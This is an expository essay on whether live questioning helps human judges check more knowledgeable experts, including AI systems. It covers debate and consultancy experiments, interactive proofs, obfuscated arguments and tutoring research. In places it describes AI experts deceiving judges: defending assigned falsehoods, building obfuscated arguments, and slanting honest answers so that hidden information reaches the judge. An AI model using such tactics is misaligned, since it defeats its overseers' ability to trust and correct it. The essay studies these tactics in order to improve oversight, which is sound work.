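# Does Live Back-and-Forth Help Human Judges Find the Truth, or Mainly Persuade Them?

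## What a live exchange adds to a static explanation, and how to score it

People often have to decide whether to believe someone who knows more than they do, as when a patient weighs a surgeon's recommendation or a programmer weighs an AI system's account of why its code is safe. Here, the judge is the person who must decide, and the expert is the better-informed speaker, human or AI. Sometimes the judge has only a static explanation, meaning a fixed text or recording. In a live exchange, each side's next message can depend on what the other has just said. This might make the judge's verdicts more accurate, or it might only persuade the judge of whatever the expert is arguing.

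*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the full transcript of one such exchange. The judge had not read "The Cool War", a science-fiction spy story, and had to decide why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The two possible answers were that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans or that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. An expert who could read the story wrote an argument for the second answer, based mainly on Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge gave each answer a 50% probability both before and after reading this argument.

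The judge then questioned the expert, whom the experimenters had told to defend the wrong answer. The judge asked for verbatim quotations, a plot summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and whatever evidence a dishonest expert would use for the other side. The expert mentioned the Cubans' arrest with a cache of arms and called the scapegoat reading a tough sell. After eleven messages from the expert, the judge voted 60–40 for the trouble-making answer, which was wrong, but added that evidence might be hidden. That suspicion was correct, because the judge had seen Pashkov pocket an invoice during the sale but not the later passage where he leaves it in a stolen car to frame the Cubans.

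### What changes when the judge can write back

A live exchange lets the expert fit the explanation to the listener. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process by which two people establish that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand "grounding". In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he first uttered it. Clark and Krych, in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, describe speakers who watch their listeners and change what they are saying in mid-sentence, which nobody can do on an audiotape. The expert can also fit the arguments to the listener's reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) distinguishes dialogue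 from a static fact-check in this way, since a chatbot can ask why someone believes a conspiracy theory and then answer those particular reasons.

The judge also gets to choose the questions. The expert's opening argument left out the Cubans' arrest, which came out only because the judge asked for the other side's evidence. But asking a question does not necessarily test a claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person reviewing an AI system's answer, and they count a reply as evidence only if it passes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Requests for clarification can guide later checks but are not evidence themselves. Most of the judge's questions about Pashkov would fail that standard because the expert decided what to quote in reply.

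The expert also learns what moves the judge. When the judge asked for evidence of Pashkov's own intentions, the expert repeated the same "disturbance" line, this time presenting it as Pashkov's explanation of his intentions. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the speakers could see the judge's probabilities after each round. An expert can use such signals to find and clear up the judge's confusion or, if dishonest, to find where the judge is easiest to mislead.

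Rapport may grow as well. The expert in the Pashkov session was always obliging ("Sure, sounds good"), and towards the end the judge apologised for pressing. It is hard to say how much this mattered in one session, but Levine holds in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people presume honesty by default. Levine also reports that merely hearing a speaker questioned can make the speaker more believable without making the judge more accurate.

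Finally, a conversation usually holds the judge's attention for longer and covers more material than a static explanation. Of these changes, this one is the most likely to spoil an experiment.

### Holding the content constant

If the Pashkov judge had got the answer right, the reason might have been the judge's questions, or it might have been the ten further messages about the story, which would have helped just as much in a single document. Michael and colleagues noted an extreme case of this problem, in which an unlimited session lets the expert reveal the whole story and the judge is no longer a non-expert. They therefore limited the length of each message and gave the judge a small penalty for every extra round. Persuasion research has the same problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the conversations in which AI systems were most persuasive lasted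 a median of 14 minutes, so it would be unfair to compare them with a leaflet that takes one minute to read.

The clearest statement of the remedy comes from research on tutoring. In *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) define the interaction hypothesis as the claim that students learn more from one-to-one tutoring than from a less interactive lesson that covers the same content. Testing it requires two lessons with matched content. One way to get them is to film the tutoring and show each film to another student. Another is to use a computer tutor, whose content researchers control, and write a text that contains everything the longest possible dialogue would have covered. Experiments often come close to matching the content but don't fully succeed. In some of the earlier experiments that VanLehn and colleagues review, one author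 wrote the textbook and another wrote the tutor's script, so the two may have differed in more than interactivity.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI experts, capped every transcript at 900 words, and had human judges either take part in the exchange or read a finished one. In the finished transcripts of a single expert under questioning, another language model had asked the questions. The comparison therefore measures what judges gain from asking their own questions, but not what they gain from having questions asked at all. Transcripts of equal length can also differ in content, since 900 words of repetition give a judge less information than 900 words of new quotation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a different control for exchanges between two experts. The experts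 write their arguments independently and the judge reads both, so any further gain from an exchange must come from the experts' replies to each other.

Strictly matching the content of a static text to that of a conversation can hide one benefit of conversation, which is that it reveals what needs explaining. In an example from VanLehn and colleagues, a tutor explaining the heart finds that the student does not know what a chamber is, and adds that it is a muscular bag that collects blood and squeezes it out. The prepared monologue lacked that sentence, but a strict experimenter would add it to the static text too. Matched experiments therefore show whether interaction helps beyond the words it delivers. If a hospital or a school only needs to know whether people do better when they can have a conversation, for whatever reason, an unmatched experiment may be enough, but its result does not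 prove that interaction itself caused the improvement.

### Consultancy, debate and scalable oversight

Much of the recent evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching for studying this before AI systems surpass every human expert. Researchers pick a task on which the AI system beats ordinary people but loses to specialists, let the ordinary people work with the system, and use the specialists (or an answer key) only to mark the results.

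The Pashkov session was a consultancy, in which one expert defends an answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the expert the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains a model to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true.

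In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it would give. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who credit the idea to Roger, compare this with ordinary consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A judge who believes everything the expert says will be right exactly as often as the expert in open consultancy, but only half the time in ordinary consultancy, whatever the expert knows. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems now, and recent work has moved towards it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tests judges only in that setting, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses a consultant who doesn't have to defend falsehoods.

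Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The proposers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one successfully. In the plain version, the debaters respond to each other but the judge only reads, so for the judge the exchange is static. In interactive debate, the judge may also speak between rounds. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede that this is a weak baseline, because a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side.

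### Scoring the verdict

Take a question with two possible answers and one expert, who defends one of them. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the expert's answer is right. Let *a* be the judge's acceptance rate for true claims and *b* the acceptance rate for false ones. When the expert is right, the judge is right by accepting; when the expert is wrong, the judge is right by rejecting, because only one other answer remains. So

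accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Other fields have reached the same formula. Levine presents it as the Park–Levine model of lie detection, in which a judge's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy on truths and on lies, weighted by how many of each they meet. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found that accuracy changed linearly with the mix of truths and lies, as the model predicts, for both live questioners and onlookers. *Mind your prevalence!* gives the medical testing version, where *a* is a test's sensitivity, 1 − *b* is its specificity and *p* is the prevalence of the disease.

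If a live exchange raises *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, accuracy changes by *p*·Δ*a* − (1 − *p*)·Δ*b*, so the exchange helps only if the first term is larger than the second. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | Static explanation | Live exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of true claims (*a*) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Acceptance of false claims (*b*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Truth advantage (*a* − *b*) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
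| Accuracy if the expert is right half the time | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy if the expert is right nine times in ten | 0.69 | 0.805 |

A conversation with the same effect on the judge does slight harm at *p* = 0.5 and a lot of good at *p* = 0.9. The break-even point is Δ*b* / (Δ*a* + Δ*b*) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57. Two research teams could therefore observe the same behaviour and report opposite conclusions because one of them assigned the expert's answers by coin toss.

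The improvement at *p* = 0.9 is somewhat suspect, though, because a judge who accepted everything would score 0.90 there, better than either column. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make this objection to accuracy as a measure of oversight. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks its answer and the judge always believes it. With a mostly truthful system, OpenTrust would have high accuracy despite involving no oversight. Their alternative, the agent score difference, takes the natural logarithm of the judge's belief in the answer the speaker defends, and subtracts its value when that answer is false from its value when that answer is true. If those beliefs are 0.6 for the false answer and 0.8 for the true one, the difference is about 0.29. The truth advantage in the table is a simpler measure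 of the same kind, and OpenTrust scores zero on both.

Scoring an exchange with one expert takes both accuracy and the truth advantage. Accuracy measures how often a judge is right with a particular expert, given how often that expert is right. The truth advantage measures how much the expert gains from honesty, which matters more if judges' approval will be used to train the expert and so change *p*. Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by setting one limit on how often a review may accept a false claim and another on how often it may fail to accept a true one. A debate between two experts is simpler to score because one side is always right, so accuracy is how often the judge picks that side.

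### Why agreement and confidence need separate scores

Persuasion is movement towards the speaker's position, whether that position is true or false, and many studies measure only persuasion. In the table, at *p* = 0.5, overall agreement with the expert rises from 0.55 to 0.725, while accuracy slips to 0.625. If *a* had instead risen from 0.70 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.50, agreement would have risen by the same amount, but accuracy would have risen to 0.725. A study that recorded only agreement could not distinguish these outcomes. Neither could a study in which the speaker always defends the truth, as a chatbot does when it argues against conspiracy theories. Such a study measures *a* but not *b*, so a listener who would believe a chatbot about anything would get a perfect score. Where the outcome is a charitable donation, there is no correct answer to score against.

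Measuring how an exchange changes a judge's view also requires recording that view beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask judges for a verdict and a confidence rating both before and after the exchange. Without the first verdict, researchers couldn't distinguish a judge who already knew the answer from one who learned it from the exchange.

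Confidence should be scored separately from accuracy because a conversation can make people surer without making them right more often. Judges are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the verdicts they give at 70% confidence should be correct. Michael and colleagues measure this by grouping verdicts into bands of stated confidence and comparing each band with its actual success rate. They report accuracy as well, which calibration cannot replace. A judge who always says 50% on questions with two equally likely answers is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

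The judge's own score also depends on confidence. Before the length penalty, it is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so answering 50–50 scores −1. If two judges are both right 65% of the time, the one who always claims 65% confidence averages about −0.93, while the one who always claims 95% averages about −1.56, which is worse than always answering 50–50. The Pashkov judge gave the right answer 40% and scored −1.32; giving it 1% would have scored −6.64, though accuracy would count one error in either case. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the verdicts. Khan and colleagues show that one can set aside the low-confidence verdicts and keep the rest, but this works only to the extent that the judge is more often right when more confident.

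## Why questioning can let a weak judge check a strong expert

The Pashkov judge asked sensible questions and still voted for the wrong answer, because the expert decided what to quote in reply. But on some mathematical problems, a judge with modest computing power can catch a lying expert with unlimited computing power almost every time by asking questions. Computer scientists showed how in the 1980s, and AI safety researchers later based their case for debate on the same theory. The proofs depend on conditions that ordinary conversations rarely meet.

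### Proofs in a book

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrasted a proof "written down in a book" with one "explained in class". They pointed out that the book is harder to write because its author has to answer every possible question in advance.

In the formal version of the book, an expert with unlimited computing power (the "prover") writes down a proof, and a judge (the "verifier") checks it by a fixed procedure. The check must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Some proof passes the check if and only if the claim is true. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of this kind.

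One example comes from graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is itself a short proof that they are isomorphic, and anyone can check it line by line. Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder. Twenty points can be relabelled in more than two billion billion ways, and nobody knows how to write a short proof that rules them all out for every such pair.

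Letting the judge ask questions doesn't help by itself. Katz (2005) explains in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that if the judge follows a fixed procedure, an all-powerful expert can predict every question and write down all the answers beforehand.

### A coin the expert cannot see

The judge gains power by tossing coins. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed how an expert can prove that two graphs are not isomorphic:

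1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result to the expert.
2. The expert names the graph that the judge started from.
3. The judge rejects the claim if the expert names the wrong one.

If the graphs are different, the relabelled copy matches only one of them, and an expert with enough computing power always names the right one. If the expert is lying, the two graphs are the same apart from their labels, so a random relabelling of one looks exactly like a random relabelling of the other. The copy then doesn't reveal which graph the coin flip selected, so even a liar with unlimited computing power can only guess, and the judge catches the lie half the time.

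With a fresh coin each round, a liar survives *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*, so the judge catches the lie about 97% of the time after five rounds and 99.9% after ten. The judge never learns how to solve the problem and doesn't have to trust the expert. As Goldwasser and colleagues put it, the judge needs to trust only the randomness of the coins.

The conversation can also be short. In Goldreich and colleagues' version, the judge sends all the relabelled graphs in one message and the expert returns all the answers in another. The exchange works better than the book because the expert cannot prepare for the questions, and that remains true with only two messages.

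This protocol needs secrecy because, as Arora and Kingsford point out in *Interactive Proofs*, an expert who saw the coin could always answer correctly. Other protocols don't, such as one Katz describes in which the judge reveals every random choice immediately. It uses the fact that two non-isomorphic graphs have twice as many distinct relabelled versions between them as two isomorphic ones (after an adjustment for symmetrical graphs). The judge picks a random rule that scatters pairs of these versions over a huge number of slots, then challenges the expert to find a pair that lands in one particular slot. The expert can do this more than half the time if the graphs are non-isomorphic, but at most a quarter of the time if they are isomorphic. The judge's questions therefore have to be unpredictable when the expert makes the claim, but they can become public afterwards.

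The judge also has to tolerate some risk of accepting a false claim. Goldreich and colleagues note that without this risk, interactive proofs can establish nothing beyond NP.

A judge who accepts a tiny risk of error can gain a great deal by questioning the expert. In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, and computer scientists widely believe that it is much larger than NP.

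The proof turns a logical claim into a claim about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so an expert who lies about one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. As a result, a single error in an enormous computation shows up almost anywhere the judge might look. Ordinary arguments don't have this property, so a judge who spot-checks a report could easily miss one false sentence among a thousand true ones.

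### Letting an opponent choose the question

Debate lets a judge check the same class of problems without coin flips. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false. Bob points to a false half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of about a trillion, this takes 40 halvings. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether one number is prime. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no false half to point to.

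The general argument is that more turns let a judge settle harder questions. With one expert and no reply, the judge can settle questions like "is there an argument that passes my check?", which make up the class NP. With an opponent, the question becomes "is there an argument that survives every reply?" Each further turn adds another layer to the question, and debates with a polynomial number of turns can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. The judge sees only one line of argument from an exponentially large tree, but that line is good evidence about the whole tree because each side has chosen its strongest moves. The judge only has to check how that line ends, just as a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score.

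The judge in these debates only reads, so the theory supports having an opponent who can reply, but it gives no reason to expect a judge who joins in to do better.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar could leave the false digit open and adapt to the pixels already shown. This may be a reason to have the expert in a live exchange commit to a definite claim before the questions begin.

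### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half is false. The theorem guarantees that he can by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, but a real AI system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of argument, and the honest one has no short rebuttal.

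*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. He therefore has to pick an interval more or less blindly. Alice's claim about that interval is probably true, in which case she wins. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most arguments have no such test. Barnes found that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in experiments.

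In their remedy, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one. Alice is rewarded only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error.

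Suppose Alice has split her argument into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by about one percentage point. An obfuscated argument therefore gains Alice very little, though it would have won in the older kind of debate.

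The main theorem shows that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns at least a known minimum reward, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of the prover's answers that are correct. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each step has only a few subclaims.

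The honest prover's guarantee also requires a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a modest number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could amount to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects such unstable arguments even when they are correct.

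This is a reasonable choice for safety, but it excludes much of mathematics and software, where one wrong line can invalidate a proof or break a program. Even with stable arguments, the guaranteed reward is only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4096, and the training process has to detect differences smaller than that. An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had an error in its main theorem, which they fixed by changing the definition of stability.

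### Putting a person in the judge's place

The judge in these theorems asks questions that the expert can't predict, gets answers that settle something checkable, and makes no mistakes in checking it, whatever else the expert says. Human judges do all three less reliably.

Judges usually ask about whatever the expert has just said, which lets the expert steer them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in each round, the judge should have a fixed probability of making a random check from a list written beforehand, and should otherwise follow the conversation. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If Lee is due to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sit on a panel from 10:15, a check for overlaps in Lee's sessions will fail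 whatever the AI system says.

Such checks can be weak, however. If one of 20 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 95% of the time, and by their formula the organiser needs 59 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 20 once would be quicker. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them. For example, a well-known random test exposes a wrong product of two matrices (grids of numbers) at least half the time, so five passes bring the risk of accepting a wrong product down to about 3%.

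Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error. If a person does each check correctly only nine times in ten, a wrong matrix product could pass each one with probability up to 0.55 instead of 0.5, and meeting the 5% target takes six checks instead of five. The effect on true claims is worse because one failed check means rejection. Even if the AI system always answers well, a correct product is guaranteed only a 53% chance of passing all six. More questions therefore make the judge less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. The researchers' simulations used a second language model as the checker, so they don't show how reliable people are. Answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

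A person may also fail to accept what a check shows. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. A debate follows only one path, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Their debate rules also require the judge to treat a single refuted point as decisive. If one debater makes a moving point and a misleading one, and the other exposes the misleading one, a human judge may well go on believing the moving one. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the ability of the AI systems. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question, and the experiments with real judges come later.

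### When the judge can check little or nothing

Economists have studied weaker judges using models of cheap talk, in which the judge cannot verify anything the expert says and the expert faces no direct penalty for lying. The judge can still learn something if the two sides' interests partly agree. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The Art of Conversation*, asked whether a judge who knows nothing can learn more from the expert by taking part in the conversation.

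Suppose a city must choose a level of spending on flood defences from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely to be the right one. The engineer knows the right level but always wants 1/12 more. The city would discount any exact figure, since the engineer has a reason to exaggerate. In a single message, the most the engineer can credibly tell the city is whether the right level is below or above 1/3.

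A conversation can do better. The engineer first says whether the right level is below or above 1/6. If it is above, the two sides hold a lottery that neither can rig, for example by naming numbers at the same moment and adding them. With probability 16/21 they go on talking, and the engineer says whether the level is below or above 5/12. Otherwise the talk ends and the city picks 7/12, the middle of the range from 1/6 to 1. An engineer whose true figure is just under 1/6 would like to exaggerate a little, but answers honestly because the talk might end and leave the city spending 7/12, which is far too much even for the engineer.

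In this case the city's average squared error falls by about 8%. Krishna and Morgan's main result is that, unless the two sides' interests are too far apart, some conversation of this kind is better for both than any single message. As in the graph protocol, the ignorant party contributes only randomness. But the gain is small, and it depends on both sides understanding the game and expecting each other to play it this way. The judge in the model can also ignore everything the expert says, and an expert who expects that has no reason to be informative.

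In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein study a speaker who wants a request granted and a listener who can check only one of the two facts that determine whether it should be. Suppose a job candidate has two skills, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and an employer wants to hire only if they add up to at least 1. If the employer chooses which skill to test, the best rule is to hire when it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. If the candidate chooses, the employer should require at least 2/3, because candidates will offer their better skill, and errors fall to one in six. The paper also shows how to compute the best rule in general. Some error is usually unavoidable, because any test that admits a deserving candidate also admits an undeserving one with the same score on the tested skill.

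So it can pay to let the expert choose the evidence, provided that the judge can verify it and demands more of it.

Their earlier paper, *Debates and Decisions* (2001), adds an opponent. Each of five facts favours one of two sides, and the listener wants to back the side with more facts but has time to hear only two. If one side presents both, the listener's best rule for deciding picks the wrong side in 4 of the 32 possible cases. If one side presents a fact and the other replies with one, the best rule picks the wrong side in 3. Under that rule, whether a fact counts as a good reply depends on which fact it answers, even though the facts are unrelated. The listener hears two facts either way, so the improvement comes from the reply, not from hearing more. The improvement is only one case in 32, and it requires a listener who sticks to a rule fixed in advance.

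### Correct verdicts with a slant

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with a skewed view of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many honest ways to win an argument. A debater can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. For instance, an AI system defending a true claim about a drug's safety might illustrate it only with true stories that make a rival company look careless.

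They analyse a form of debate in which one side reports a probability for each step of a long calculation and the other may challenge any step. The judge checks only the challenged step and must allow a small margin of error because the check relies on random samples. The first debater can therefore shift every reported probability slightly in one direction without losing. The verdict is still correct, but the pattern of shifts carries information about a second, hidden question. The amount of information grows with the square of the shift in each round and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer exchange can let the debater convey more. As a partial remedy, they suggest looking for a persistent shift across several rounds as well as for errors in single ones.

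The measure is the amount of information the transcript reveals about the hidden question. It doesn't show whether a reader would notice that information or be misled by it. Still, experiments that score only the final verdict would not detect any such effect, because the judge answers the assigned question correctly.

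## Fitting the explanation to the listener: evidence from tutoring

A tutor knows the answer and wants the student to understand it, so the student doesn't have to watch for deception. Experiments on tutoring can therefore show what an expert achieves just by fitting an explanation to the listener. They usually measure learning with a test that students take afterwards without help.

### Seven experiments in physics

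VanLehn and colleagues asked students questions like this: when a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, which vehicle experiences the greater force, and whose motion changes more? The forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because it has less mass. A common mistake is to think that the truck pushes harder.

Each student typed an answer with an explanation, worked on the flaws in it, and then saw a model answer. In most of the experiments, only the middle stage differed between groups. Some students discussed their answer with an experienced physics teacher, by typing or speaking. Others used one of two computer tutors, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor, which tried to draw the explanation out of them with questions. The control group read short lessons and then revised their answers. The researchers had made these lessons by turning Why2-Atlas's dialogues into plain text.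 For example, the tutor's question about which way gravity pulls a pumpkin became a statement that it pulls downwards.

In the first experiment, 86 students who had already studied college physics completed the course. All four groups improved. Their average scores on a multiple-choice test, adjusted for starting scores, ranged from 76% to 79%, and the readers scored highest. The readers took about an hour, while the tutored students took two to three. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, which would lift an average student to the 84th percentile, but it could have missed a small one. A later experiment, which added harder questions and a second test after a week, found no clear difference on any single measure, though 14 of the 17 favoured the tutor.

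The result changed when VanLehn and colleagues gave the same lessons to novices, who had never taken college physics and whose only preparation was a ten-page introduction. Readers averaged 57%, students who typed to a human tutor averaged 66%, and students who spoke to one averaged 74%. The advantage over reading was 0.80 standard deviations for typing and 1.64 for speaking.

| Experiments | Students | What the control group read | Result |
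|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Had studied college physics | Matched lessons at their level | No clear difference |
| 2 | Had studied college physics | Textbook extracts, with no questions to answer | Tutoring better |
| 4 | Novices | Matched lessons for physics students | Tutoring better |
| 5 | Novices | A shorter set of the same lessons | Human tutoring better for the weakest students only |
| 6 and 7 | Novices | Matched lessons for novices | Almost no difference |

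Experiment 2 shows how much a poorly matched text can distort a comparison. Students who read the textbook extracts did no better than students who had no teaching, and they scored about one standard deviation below students who used the computer tutor. But the extracts were less coherent than the matched lessons, and they introduced ideas more than they applied them to problems like those on the test.

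The other results suggest that conversation helps when a text assumes something the reader doesn't know. For example, the lessons for physics students assumed they knew that horizontal and vertical motion can be analysed separately. A novice might get lost there, and a tutor could stop and explain. Once the researchers rewrote the lessons for novices and taught the prerequisites first, students who only read them did about as well as students with a computer tutor.

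Tutoring may help for reasons other than extra explanation. VanLehn and colleagues also suggest that a student who has to keep answering questions cannot skim the difficult parts, and that people learn from having their wrong attempts corrected. The experiments can't separate these causes, especially because the human tutors were free to add content and the researchers could match it only roughly. The spoken lessons also took about twice as long as the reading.

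The finding that a well-pitched text is as good as a tutor has the weakest support for spoken tutoring by a person, the kind that worked best. Experiments 6 and 7 used only computer tutors from the early 2000s that often failed to recognise a correct answer. In experiment 1, the human tutors had to type, and students waited an average of 24 seconds for each reply.

### Two standard deviations, or less than one

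In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes. That would move an average student to the 98th percentile, and the figure became a standard argument for one-to-one teaching.

Later estimates are much lower. In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS are intelligent tutoring systems), VanLehn reports averages from a 2011 review. Compared with learning the same content without a tutor, human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 79th percentile. Software that responds to each step of a student's working raised them by 0.76, and software that checks only the final answer by 0.31. Feedback on each step helps a lot, but finer-grained conversation about the steps adds little, a pattern VanLehn calls the interaction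 plateau.

The two top figures look more alike than the evidence warrants, because they come from different sets of experiments and the human average is based on only ten. In the ten experiments that compared human tutors directly with step-based software, the tutors did better by 0.21 on average, though the difference was statistically reliable in only three. VanLehn also counts the written lessons from the physics experiments as step-based tutoring, so the plateau partly reflects the results of those experiments.

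The size of the benefit also depends on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combined 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations. The gain varied greatly with whether researchers used their own tests or standardised ones. A tutor who covers what is on the test will appear more effective than one who teaches the subject more broadly.

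Human tutors may do no better than good software partly because they adapt to their students less than one might expect. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviews studies of recorded sessions and concludes that tutors usually notice which correct ideas a student lacks but rarely find out which false ones the student believes. Telling tutors what their students had not yet learned made the tutoring more effective, but telling them about students' specific misconceptions generally did not. Tutors who stayed with the same student for a long time did no better than tutors who switched between students.

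Students also ask few questions. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students preparing for an important course asked about 3.3 substantive questions an hour. The tutor set the agenda and asked most of the questions. A judge who behaves like these students will leave the choice of questions to the expert, which is harmless only if the expert is honest.

### Learning from someone else's conversation

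If much of the benefit comes from the student's own thinking, a tutor might not need to tailor anything. Michelene Chi and colleagues tested this in 2001 by forbidding tutors to explain or give feedback. The tutors could use only general prompts such as "What were you thinking there?" Their students learned as much as students who had ordinary tutoring.

*Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) analyses an experiment on teaching diffusion, the process by which a drop of dye spreads through water. Five tutors each taught two university students on camera, and also recorded a lecture on the same material without a student present. Another 40 students, who had no tutor of their own, watched the recordings in pairs. Half saw a tutoring session and half saw a lecture, and each pair filled in the same workbook of problems as the tutored students.

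On questions that applied the ideas to new situations, the pairs who watched tutoring improved more than the pairs who watched lectures, whose improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no difference between the pairs who watched tutoring and the students who were tutored. With only ten tutored students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but an earlier study by Chi's group, using physics problems, gave the same result.

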